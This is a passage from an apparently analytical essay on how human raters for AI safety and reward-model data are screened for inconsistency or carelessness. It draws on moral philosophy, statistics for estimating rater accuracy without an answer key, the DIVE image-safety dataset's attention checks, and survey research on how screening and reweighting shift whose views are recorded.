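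The score of 0 makes even the reactor pair look clearer than it is. Raters gave the first prompt 79.6 on average and the second 64.7. Perhaps "ignoring alarms" frightened them, or perhaps they thought someone who wants more power is less dangerous than someone who wants a runaway reaction. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability. Its averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two prompts, so large shifts in one direction must have roughly cancelled large shifts in the other.

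Companies that wrote their own test pairs would face the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" are a valid pair. A request for a racist joke can be harmful without being dangerous, so a careful rater would answer the two questions differently.

A follow-up survey of fifteen people adds little. The researchers report that rewording a prompt shifted the average score by 17.7 points across two pairs, but that only 13% of participants shifted by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile.

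### Strict raters and the ends of the scale

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm ratings. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was -0.65. If that is right, inconsistent raters make the training data more permissive as well as adding random error.

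This result doesn't come from repeated answers, or even from the seven pairs. Three language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated the variance of the rater's scores (a measure of how spread out they are). They divided it by the variance they would expect if they drew the same number of that rater's scores at random:

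$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)]}$$

Here $a$ is the rater and $t$ is the theme. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives more similar scores to prompts on one theme than to a random selection of prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of stable preferences.

The scale itself might make strict raters look consistent, because a rater who marks everything near 100 can't vary much. On a scale from 0 to 100, the variance can reach 2,500 for someone whose average is 50 but only 900 for someone whose average is 90. Dividing a rater's variance within themes by her own baseline deals with the simplest version of this problem. Someone who rates every prompt between 95 and 100 has a small variance within themes and an equally small baseline, so her ratio is about 1.

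But the division doesn't help when a rater reaches the top of the scale on only some themes. Suppose two people score five prompts about self-harm, from mild to severe, and five everyday prompts. The strict rater gives the self-harm prompts 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the everyday prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The lenient rater gives the self-harm prompts 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100, and the everyday prompts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. On self-harm, the strict rater's ratio is about 0.05 and the lenient rater's is about 1.4. Neither has contradicted herself, and both might give exactly the same scores a month later.

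Lenient raters get the same advantage on mild themes, where their scores bunch near 0, so the overall effect depends on the mix of themes. Li and colleagues built their prompts from a safety benchmark, so themes where strict raters' scores bunch near 100 are probably common.

The design of PluriHarms makes the ratio hard to interpret for another reason. Li and colleagues generated eleven versions of each original prompt, from benign to plainly harmful, and picked the final 150 from these. They wanted prompts of varying harmfulness, so a rater who sees the differences should spread out her scores. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, the ratio varies more than four times as much between themes as between raters, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts.

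Asking the same people about the same prompts again would distinguish instability from discrimination, if the analysis allowed for the scale's limits. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

The paper's abstract also overstates what happens when a company removes inconsistent raters. It reports that average ratings shift by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

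The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To get this figure, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results, although no company would apply both filters. Some verdicts would also flip with any random half of the raters, especially since Li and colleagues designed 64% of the prompts to fall near the middle of the scale.

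The 17 flips still matter because, if the consistent raters are also the strict ones, a company that keeps only their ratings will train a stricter system and may believe it has just cleaned its data.

### Noise, inattention and consistent misreading

Existing models can already give each rater and each question its own level of noise, so a statistician might object that no new theory is needed. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a single noise term hides differences in what a company should do, which is to discard a non-attitude, ask again more carefully about a constructed preference, and repair the question or interface behind an artefact. This is a good answer as far as it goes, since knowing that a rater is noisy isn't enough to decide whether to replace her or rewrite the question. Their other answer, that the noise leans towards permissiveness, rests on the doubtful ratio. They also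 concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

Inattention is harder to rule out as an explanation for inconsistent ratings. Someone watching television could easily rate the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, but their appendices contain no analysis that supports this. They also point out that inconsistency varies with wording and content. Inattention might vary with content too, because people probably pay less attention to greetings than to questions about slavery. Non-attitudes and inattention can produce identical scores, but they call for different remedies.

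Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who consistently misreads a criterion will pass all their consistency checks. For example, a rater who thinks "harmful" means "rude" will give a polite request for poison a low harm score every time. Similarly, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on, and each can apply her own meaning consistently. To find such differences, the researchers recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria and testing whether particular questions work differently in different groups.

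## The view that careful procedure does not show that a judge is reliable

An interview can catch a rater who thinks "harmful" means "rude", but a rater who understands the word and has terrible moral views is harder to catch. Kelly and McGrath's *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) describes one such person, who believes in random killing. His belief can meet all of Rawls's later conditions, even though nearly every careless rater knows that it is wrong.

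We learn more when a rater fails a check than when she passes one. Mara's habit of clicking the left-hand answer gives us no evidence about the answers, and we can conclude this without judging which answer was better. If she reads both answers, her label can depend on their content, but it may depend on the wrong parts. The man who believes in random killing can also pay close attention to the details of a case. We can't tell whether a judge responds to the right details without deciding which ones matter, and that is a moral question.

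An outsider also cannot judge a moral judge's reliability by her results, as a farmer can judge a weather forecaster's by counting how often the predicted rain arrived. The outsider would need to know which of her verdicts were correct, and if he could already tell that, he would have little need for her judgment.

### Bad starting points can survive reflection

Defenders of reflective equilibrium rely on its later stages to deal with such beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that someone who has gone through those stages usually has a more credible view than someone whose opinions cover a few cases and contradict each other. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer careful judges to careless ones, but the better judge may still be a bad one.

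The defenders also admit that a man firmly committed to random killing may still be committed to it at the end of the process. They compare him to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches unreasonable findings while apparently following scientific procedure. The comparison also helps the critics, because we know the creationist is wrong from other people's work dating rocks and comparing genomes, and checking how carefully he kept his notebooks wouldn't reveal it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who considers reflective equilibrium the only defensible method, agrees that we can grant that a person is well informed and has reflected conscientiously without granting that he is justified in accepting the principles he ends up with.

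In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson argues that a bad view can survive careful thought because reflective equilibrium leaves so much to a person's own inclinations. Someone using the method starts from judgments she feels sure of, and when two of them conflict, she changes whichever she is comfortable changing. Some people firmly believe the gambler's fallacy, for example that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely, and a correct explanation doesn't always change their minds. As a teenager, McPherson himself lost a little money betting that a friend was wrong about the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, even after the friend had clearly explained the answer. He thinks moral mistakes can be just as hard to correct. Someone might be certain that pain is bad except on future Tuesdays, and remain unmoved when people tell her that the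 exception is arbitrary.

One repair would be to admit only starting points that are reasonable to hold. This keeps out random killing and the Tuesday exception, but McPherson thinks it leaves only the "hollow shell" of a method. Almost everyone already agrees that we should start from reasonable judgments and revise them in reasonable ways, but people disagree about which judgments and revisions are reasonable. If a company told its staff to keep the labels of raters with reasonable values, the staff would still have to work out whose values were reasonable.

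McPherson has a similar complaint about disputes over method. Someone seeking a wide reflective equilibrium has to weigh every reasonable argument, including arguments for ignoring some of her own judgments. For instance, philosophers disagree about whether to trust verdicts on particular cases over general principles, and whether verdicts on far-fetched cases should count at all. The method doesn't settle these disputes for her. Scanlon regards this openness as a strength. He argues that the method still isn't empty, because under it nobody may declare a class of judgments justified in advance, or exclude a class of considered judgments from the process. That is a real restriction, but it wouldn't help a company choose between two careful raters who disagree.

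Rawls might answer that he never claimed to show that anyone's moral judgments are right. He wrote in 1974 that reflective equilibrium is "a kind of psychology" and doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. On this reading, the method systematically describes a person's moral outlook. McPherson replies that this description is either a step towards finding out what is right, in which case the hard part remains, or the whole aim of ethics, which most ethicists would indignantly deny. Similarly, predicting raters' judgments well is enough for a reward model, as for Delphi, only if prediction is the whole aim.

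Suppose a company wants to train a model on what its raters would think after hearing every reasonable argument. McPherson doubts that there is a fact about this, because the order in which a person hears the arguments could change what she concludes. He also warns against assuming that real people should copy ideal ones. A player with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation, but an average player who tried this would play much worse than usual.

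Failing some process checks isn't reliable evidence against a judge either. Rawls discards judgments from people who stand to gain from the verdict. McPherson, following Kelly and McGrath, objects that this rule discards what oppressed people think about oppression. They stand to gain from a verdict in their favour, but they may also know more about the subject than anyone else. The rule is only a rough guide to where bias is likely. The case against a rater who hasn't read the answers is much stronger, because she had no chance to respond to them.

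### Judgments that respond to the wrong feature

Another way to test a judge is to find out what affects her judgments. If something irrelevant affects them, we have a reason to distrust them, however careful she was. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer used this idea against a large class of moral judgments.

They drew on experiments with imaginary cases. In one, the driver of a runaway trolley can hit a switch so that it kills one workman instead of five, and most people think he may do so. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think this would be wrong, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case produced more activity in areas that researchers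 associate with emotion.

The team proposed that emotion drives judgments such as "don't push him". Philosophers call these judgments deontological because they treat some acts as wrong even when those acts would have the best results. The team thought more deliberate reasoning drives consequentialist judgments, which favour whatever has the best results. Greene and Singer concluded that the evidence gives us reason to distrust the deontological judgments but not the consequentialist ones.

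In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) examines several arguments for that conclusion, including some that he suspects Greene and Singer use only for rhetorical force. The crudest argument is that emotion is a bad guide. Berker replies that a long philosophical tradition treats emotions as a way of noticing what matters, and that calling a judgment emotional doesn't refute this tradition.

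A more careful version treats emotional reactions as heuristics, mental shortcuts that save effort but sometimes give wrong answers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people rely on such shortcuts when they reason about probability. They could call some of the answers mistakes because they already knew the right ones. People disagree about the right answers in ethics, so Berker says we can't assume that a kind of thinking that fails elsewhere also fails there.

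His objection also weakens Rawls's argument that habits useful in other inquiries should help in ethics too. If the failure of emotional shortcuts elsewhere doesn't show that they fail in ethics, then the success of careful thought elsewhere doesn't show that it succeeds in ethics, though both conclusions may be sensible guesses. Rawls has a stronger argument about factual knowledge, since someone who misunderstands what happened is judging a different case from the real one.

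Greene and Singer also argue that humans evolved a strong reaction against close-up violence because our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range. Berker answers that evolution presumably also gave us our capacities for consequentialist judgment and mathematics, so an evolutionary origin can't discredit the reaction to violence without discrediting those too.

According to the argument that Berker takes most seriously, we shouldn't trust deontological judgments because they respond to whether a harm is personal, which is morally irrelevant. Singer defends the claim of irrelevance by saying that it doesn't matter whether a killer used a method available a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries.

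Berker points out that this answer is a moral judgment, which no brain scan supports. He adds that we could delete every mention of emotion, evolution and separate mental systems from the argument without weakening it. The argument would then consist of a claim about which features people respond to and a moral claim about whether those features matter.

Berker also doubts the claim about features. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people on a giant revolving tray in a trolley's path. You can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will hit a bystander and kill him. Kamm thinks you may push it, although ramming a tray into someone seems a very personal way to kill. Greene later conceded that his original definition of personal harm was wrong. Berker suspects that once researchers find the feature people respond to, we may think that it does matter morally. Deontologists can also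 accuse their opponents of ignoring something relevant, such as the fact that people lead separate lives and that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. The two sides are then back to the ethical argument they were having before the brain-scanning research.

In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply circulated as a work in progress, Greene (2010) accepts that no scientific finding yields a moral conclusion without a moral premise, but he argues that such findings can still be useful. For example, research suggests that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death penalty cases. If we add the premise that juries ought to treat race as irrelevant, it follows that some of their decisions are unfair. No experiment supports that premise, but the research gives us more reason to think that juries violate it.

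Greene also defends a later definition of personal harm. In a 2009 study, he and his colleagues found that people's verdicts depended on "personal force", roughly whether the agent pushes the victim directly or harms him indirectly, such as by using a switch. Berker had suggested that people object to pushing partly because they doubt it would save the five. Greene replies that his team measured such doubts, and that allowing for them reduced the difference between the switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%. Berker also complained that the team never asked whether people would find it just as bad to force the man off the bridge at knifepoint. If they would, muscular force can't fully explain their verdicts.

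Greene is right that facts can be important in a moral argument, and Berker is right that they support a moral conclusion only when combined with a moral premise. The jury example is convincing because people on both sides of the death penalty debate can accept the premise about race. The premise about personal harm is less of an obstacle than it first seems, since Berker grants that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters in itself whether someone kills with his bare hands or from a distance. But he denies that deontological judgments rest on such a crude distinction. Much of the dispute is therefore about what people are responding to when they make these judgments, and experiments can help answer that question. Königs (2018) reports that Greene has since modified his argument several times and made a considerable effort to show that his findings matter.

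A company can use the same kind of argument on its raters if it picks its premise carefully. If labels change when a user's name suggests a different race, almost everyone will agree that this is a fault. But suppose raters condemn a lie more harshly when the liar deceives his own mother. People disagree about whether family ties make a betrayal worse, so even if the experiment were just as well designed, the company couldn't call this effect a fault without taking a side.

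Sometimes we should trust a judgment even when a check counts against it. Berker imagines that the same part of the brain is active when people commit an elementary logical fallacy and when they judge that killing infants is wrong. He thinks we should keep the judgment and wait for scans that can make finer distinctions. If someone found that the judgment rested on the fallacy, we should give it up because of the fallacy, not the scan. Berker allows that the scan might have led us to look for the fallacy. A company whose checks suggest a process fault could likewise look more closely at a label before throwing it out.

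### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians can estimate how accurate raters are even when nobody knows the right answers, which seems to be what an outsider needs. Dawid and Skene developed a method for doing this with medical records, where several doctors may classify the same patient differently, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Researchers now use it and methods based on it to combine labels from online raters.

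Dawid and Skene assume that every item has a true class that nobody observes, such as "harmful" or "harmless" for a company's raters. They also assume that each rater has a fixed chance of recognising each class, and that raters err independently, so when one gets an item of a given class wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong.

Let $\pi$ be the share of items that are harmful, $\alpha_j$ the chance that rater $j$ recognises a harmful item, and $\beta_j$ the chance that she recognises a harmless one. Write $x_j = 1$ if she labels the item harmful and $x_j = 0$ if she labels it harmless. The probability of the labels on one item is then

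$$P(x) = \pi \prod_j \alpha_j^{x_j}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-x_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_j (1-\beta_j)^{x_j}\beta_j^{1-x_j}$$

The left-hand term covers the possibility that the item is harmful, and the right-hand term the possibility that it is harmless. A computer searches for the values of $\pi$, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ that maximize the probability of the labels the company collected.

If we swap the two hidden classes, $\pi$ becomes $1-\pi$, every $\alpha_j$ becomes $1-\beta_j$ and every $\beta_j$ becomes $1-\alpha_j$. The two terms change places and their sum stays the same. So for every solution in which the raters are mostly right, another in which they are mostly wrong fits the labels equally well. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the two solutions give the same probability to any labels the raters could produce.

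Take three independent raters and two equally common classes, and suppose that each rater is as good at recognising one class as the other. Every pair of raters agrees on 68% of items. If all three have accuracy $a$, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.68, \qquad (2a-1)^2 = 2 \times 0.68 - 1 = 0.36$$

So $2a-1$ is either 0.6 or −0.6, and $a$ is either 0.8 or 0.2. (With only two raters, many pairs of unequal accuracies would also give 68% agreement. The third rater rules those out.) Under either solution, all three raters will agree on 52% of items. These unanimous verdicts are right 98.5% of the time if the raters' accuracy is 0.8, and wrong 98.5% of the time if it is 0.2.

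Only the assumption that raters do better than chance favors 0.8 over 0.2. Programmers often build it in by starting the computer's search from the majority vote. In medicine the assumption is easy to defend, since surgeons and pathologists can later check many diagnoses. For moral labels it is a modest moral assumption. If we are sure that a plan to torture a child for fun is harmful, and all three raters label it harmful, that result is 64 times as likely with an accuracy of 0.8 as with 0.2, so one moral claim that hardly anyone doubts is almost enough to choose between the solutions.

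Shared moral error is a bigger problem, because it breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose the three raters grew up with the same moral outlook, which is right about 70% of harmful items and 70% of harmless ones. Each rater follows the outlook 80% of the time and makes an independent slip the rest of the time. Every pair still agrees on 68% of items, and the method still gives an accuracy of 0.8. But a rater is right only when she follows the outlook and it is right, or when she slips and it is wrong:

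$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

The company would have measured how closely its raters followed their shared outlook, but it would think it had measured how often they were right. If it hired a thousand more people like them, the majority would follow the outlook almost perfectly and be right about 70% of the time. The torture example wouldn't expose the error if the outlook is right about torture, as most outlooks are. Statistical models that allow for correlated errors can help when only some raters share the outlook. They may reveal two groups that disagree systematically, but someone still has to decide which group is mistaken.

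### Trusting judges without proof

The best reply to these critics is that they ask for something no inquiry can provide. Scientists test one instrument against another, but they have to trust their eyes to read both, and any proof that eyes are reliable would itself use observations. If we had to certify every source with another before trusting it, we could never begin. Berker makes a related point when he says that people who draw moral conclusions from science must already trust scientific and mathematical judgments, even though the capacity to make them presumably evolved too.

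This reply justifies starting from what careful people think. Nobody should dismiss their moral judgments merely because no one outside ethics has certified them. The reply also gives a company a reason to begin with raters who read and think.

The need to start by trusting some judgments doesn't show that any particular judge deserves that trust, because astrologers have the same need. McPherson calls astrology a hopeless discipline, one that can't reach its goals by its own methods, and he thinks it would be absurd for an astrologer to dismiss criticism from physics because only astrology can assess astrology. Scientists began by trusting their eyes, but they went on to predict eclipses that their opponents could also see. McPherson gives several reasons to worry that ethics is in a weaker position than science. Moral disagreement is deep and seems impossible to settle, and our moral beliefs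 may be shaped by emotion and by a wish to excuse the way we already live. He doesn't conclude that ethics is hopeless, but he thinks philosophers who rely on reflective equilibrium haven't yet answered the charge that it is.

The reply also undermines the plan of choosing judges without looking at their verdicts. If we may trust some beliefs without proof, one of them should surely be that random killing is wrong. Most of us are more certain of that than of any theory about what makes a good judge. We can then reject Kelly and McGrath's man because of what he believes, but Rawls wanted to avoid choosing judges by their beliefs. A company could do so openly by writing down a few moral claims that nearly everyone accepts and checking its raters against them. This would catch him and anyone else who gets basic moral questions backwards. It wouldn't catch careful raters who share a mistake about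 a question the company can't answer itself, and the company needs their judgment most on those questions.

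## The view that screening raters removes values along with errors

If careful raters share a moral mistake, a company will most likely hear about it from raters who don't share it. Those raters will disagree with most of their colleagues, and a company screening for errors may take this for carelessness. Some researchers therefore object to screening methods that treat unusual answers as bad data.

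Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an early case for this view in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which argues against the idea that every item has one correct label. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting method, CrowdTruth, in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*. The method allows for disagreement caused by an unclear item, labels that fit the item badly, or a worker's poor performance. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that dataset builders usually try to minimise variation between raters, although many questions are subjective or have several plausible answers.

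*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical framework that separates several sources of variation in ratings, including difficult items, biased raters and passing noise. The framework can assume one true answer for everyone or a different one for each person, and it includes a test of which assumption suits a task better. If the test favoured different answers for different people, a company would still have to decide whose answers to train on.

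Some disagreement clearly reflects what raters believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked politically and demographically diverse people to rate how toxic posts were. Conservative raters, and raters who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Much of the information in their labels is about the raters themselves, and few companies would want to train on the part that comes from racism. The view is defensible if it means that a company should know when a screen removes a viewpoint and should decide openly whether to remove it.

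### Careless raters who agree with everyone

The danger is greatest when a company screens raters by their answers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods: CrowdTruth's worker score, a statistical model called MACE, and average agreement with other raters. They needed datasets that still included answers from known spammers, people whom the datasets' makers had caught doing careless or dishonest work. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 items, and 15% of the raters were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their working lives, and 19% were spammers.

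The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4% of raters. When they removed more than about 5%, every method moved the average answer away from the average among honest raters. On the workers' survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. If 70% of careful raters call each item safe, someone who always clicks "safe" will match a careful rater 70% of the time, but two careful raters will match each other only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). A company that ranked raters by how often they matched others would put the person who always clicks "safe" above the average careful rater, and well above a careful rater who often saw harm.

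Fleisig and colleagues did not test attention checks or time limits, and they suggest adding both. The datasets' makers had used those checks to help decide which raters were spammers, so the results depend on those decisions being mostly right.

### A dataset built to preserve disagreement

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) wanted raters to disagree when they built DIVE, a dataset about the safety of AI-generated images, but they still had to remove careless ones. For *Whose View of Safety?*, they recruited 23 to 25 people in each of thirty groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, shown with the prompts that produced them. Raters scored how harmful they found each image, and how harmful they thought others would find it, on a five-point scale from "Not at all harmful" to "Completely harmful". After screening, 637 raters and 31,980 ratings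 remained, not counting answers to attention checks.

When rating harm to themselves, women tended to give higher scores than men, and Black raters higher scores than White raters. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters averaged 1.2 and White raters 0.77. The probability that a Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The gaps narrowed when raters predicted what others would find harmful.

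Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other more than with other raters, but still not very much. On a measure where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else, the same as the score across the whole dataset. Overall agreement would probably have been higher with ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images that had divided an earlier panel of trained raters.

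Differences between groups can still change a verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and used each panel's average score to decide whether an image was safe. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about one in eighteen, that panels of everyone else usually passed. This matters if those images insult the group that flagged them.

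### Calling a dog harmless

According to Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025), the researchers removed 70 of 707 raters. Twenty had submitted fewer than 45 ratings or answered fewer than four of the five attention checks. Software flagged others who did badly on the checks, finished in under about twenty minutes, wrote fewer than two comments, answered inconsistently, or chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times. Reviewers then read each flagged rater's answers and decided whether to keep that rater.

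Each attention check was an image that the researchers considered completely harmless, such as a photo of an Irish dog for the prompt "Photo of an Irish dog". To pass, a rater had to mark the image "Not at all harmful". This required giving the researchers' own answer about harm, the question the dataset was meant to leave open.

A rater could sincerely dispute that the dog is harmless, perhaps believing that breeding pedigree dogs is cruel, or that image generators exploit artists and so every picture they make does some harm. The question about other people is easier to dispute, since some people are terrified of dogs. But such raters are rare, and the reviewers could excuse a wrong answer if the rater had explained it or chosen "Unsure". The check therefore probably removed almost no sincere opinions from DIVE. The same design would remove more if the harmless image were a wedding photo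 of two brides, because many religious conservatives would fail it by answering honestly.

The five checks also let through anyone who marks every image "Not at all harmful". The researchers added the limit of 35 to catch such raters, but a rater who honestly thinks most of the images are harmless will exceed it too. In 366 of the 1,000 pairs, all five trained raters on the earlier panel had found nothing unsafe. No corresponding flag catches a rater who calls everything except the attention checks harmful, so the automatic stage screens lenient raters more strictly than harsh ones. An instructed item, such as an image containing the words "choose Unsure", would catch careless raters without asking them to judge harm.

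The manual review also relied on judgment. Reviewers treated identical scores for harm to oneself and harm to others as a possible sign of low effort, though a rater may think that other people react as she does. Comments were optional, but a rater could be flagged for writing too few, and thoughtful comments could keep her from being removed, which may favour people who write easily.

Google left the removed raters' answers in the published file, so other researchers can check whether those raters were more lenient than the rest. The file marks who was removed but not why, which makes it hard to tell how much each rule contributed.

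### Who fails

Much of the selection happens before raters take any checks. DIVE's recruits had to live in the United States or Britain, speak fluent English, have some education beyond school, and have an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier jobs. They also had to volunteer for studies with harmful content. People who find violent images unbearable probably didn't volunteer, and they might have given the highest harm scores.

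Some of the best evidence on the checks themselves comes from a survey in Germany. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, studied 4,026 members of a panel recruited at random from the general population. In the text above a question, they hid an instruction to click on the survey's logo instead of answering, and about 61% did so. They then compared the whole sample with the people left after removing either everyone who missed the instruction or everyone who spent less than 0.3 seconds per word on the page.

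| Share of the sample | Everyone | After the instruction check | After the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | 13.3% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Women | 48.2% | 51.6% | 49.8% |
| Lowest education level | 15.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| Highest education level | 33.2% | 35.8% | 33.1% |

The chance of being removed differed by education more than these small changes suggest. About 52% of the least educated people passed the instruction check, against 66% of the most educated. The time limit seems fairer to the less educated only because two kinds of mistake cancelled out. It removed many educated people who read quickly and had followed the instruction, and it kept many less educated people who spent long enough on the page but missed the instruction.

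Other studies find similar patterns, with exceptions. The polling company YouGov found that removing a line break from a check helped people with small screens pass it, and that phone users tend to be younger, poorer or less educated. In Rettig and Blom's survey, however, phone users passed more often than computer users.

*Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people excluded for failing attention checks with 919 who met every criterion. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, autism and ADHD, so the checks may have removed people with unusual minds. But the excluded group was small, and careless clicking could produce the same differences by pulling scores towards the middle of the scale.

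### How far the recorded values move

Changing the mix of people doesn't necessarily change the values a company records by much. Suppose support for a policy were 20 percentage points higher among the least educated Germans than among everyone else. Cutting their share from 15.5% to 13.2% would lower overall support by about half a point.

The people who fail may also think differently from similar people who pass. Even then, removing them has a limited effect on the average if there are few of them. If $f$ is the share of ratings removed, then

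$$\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}} = f\,(\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{removed}})$$

In DIVE, the share removed, $f$, is about 8.5%. If the removed raters had scored images one point lower on average than the rest, removing them would have raised the overall mean by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Individual verdicts near a threshold could still flip, as some did when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered by consistency.

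Heavier screening doesn't always change results much either. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding*, Lundmark (2025) reports that excluding everyone who failed a check would have discarded 77,119 people, or 40% of the data from a collection of survey experiments. The measured effects became somewhat stronger, but the experiments' main conclusions stayed the same. Li and three colleagues (2022) found that ignoring inattention gives a biased picture of political attitudes and behaviour. These findings are compatible because carelessness can distort estimates of how many people hold a view without changing which version of a question gets more support. Li's finding is more relevant to a company that wants to know how common a moral view is.

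"Biased" assumes, though, that the attentive people's answers are the right benchmark. A defender of disagreement could say that inattentive people hold different views and the screen removes those views. Comparing those who pass with those who fail can't settle this, but varying the length of the task might. In Rettig and Blom's experiment, 79% followed the instruction when it stood alone, but only 41% did when it came at the end of four paragraphs. A company could randomly give half its raters a short version of the material and half a long one. If the answers of those who passed each version matched, the long version's check would seem to have removed few distinctive views. Rettig and Blom recommend shortening the text anyway, which keeps more people in the sample and gives them a better chance of answering properly.

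### Careless answers distort minority views too

Keeping everyone in isn't neutral either, because careless answers can obscure those of a small group. In a survey of 60,000 people where 1% belong to a minority and 2% click at random, about half of the 1,200 random clickers will say yes when asked if they belong to the minority. The minority has only 600 real members, so about half of the people who appear to belong to it will be random clickers.

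Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, found signs of this in a large American election survey that had already removed its worst respondents. They looked for people who supported both more and fewer police, or both legal abortion on request and a total ban. Dropping these people and reweighting the rest barely changed the overall vote estimates. But 240 of the 839 people who identified as transgender contradicted themselves at least once, about three times the usual rate. Excluding them raised Biden's 2020 lead over Trump among transgender voters from 59 points to 69.

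Blatte and Schaffner suspect that some of the 240 had ticked "transgender" by mistake, which would explain why they voted more like the rest of the country. But the survey can't show how many had made that mistake and how many were transgender people with less common politics. Asking them about their gender identity again some months later would help separate the two groups. In a related experiment, 53% of people who had supported both raising and cutting police spending said they had meant to. Some may have been defending a careless answer, but if others were sincere, the screen removed opinions as well as errors.

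Simulations avoid this uncertainty because their designers know each rater's real view. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and gave each item five labels. As the two groups disagreed on more items, standard methods lost the minority's view more often. The paper's own method, which estimates a separate answer for each group, recovered most of the minority's views. But raising the rate of random answers from zero to 25% cut its accuracy for the minority by 4.2% on average. With five labels per item, about a third of items would have no minority label ($0.8^5 = 0.33$), and many others would have only one, so a single careless answer could misrepresent the group's view of an item.

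Their method needs someone to name the groups in advance, and it assumes that all attentive members of a group give the same answer. That assumption can be far from true, since DIVE's young Black raters agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders. An attentive rater who disagreed with the rest of a minority group would still look like a spammer.

### Reweighting

A company can screen first and then give more weight to the remaining members of groups whose share fell. In the German survey, a weight of 1.17 (15.5 divided by 13.2) for each of the least educated people who passed would restore the group's original share. The order matters because groups that pollsters struggle to reach also tend to fail checks more often. In the 2020 American survey, the weights meant to make the sample representative amplified the least reliable answers, since people who had contradicted themselves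 twice received an average weight of 1.38, against 0.98 for people who never had.

Weighting can restore a group's share of the sample but not the views of the people who were removed. If the young men who failed a check were more lenient than those who passed, giving more weight to those who passed corrects the share of young men but still leaves out the more lenient view.

Someone also has to choose which population the weights should reproduce and decide who belongs in each group. DIVE has roughly equal numbers of raters in thirty groups, which makes the groups easier to compare but doesn't match the population of any country. It also counts Middle Eastern people as East Asian. The average score for personal harm is about 0.96 when DIVE's five ethnic groups are weighted equally, but it would be about 0.87 in a population that was 60% White and 10% each of the others. That difference is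 as large as the effect of removing raters who scored a full point lower than everyone else.

A company could match its raters to the residents of a country, its own customers, or the people the images depict. It can't use statistics to choose among these groups, because the choice determines whose sense of harm counts. Matching the adult population would also restore the weight of people with racist beliefs, in proportion to their numbers. If the company then lowers their weight because of those beliefs, it is applying a moral standard.

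## What a failed attention check shows

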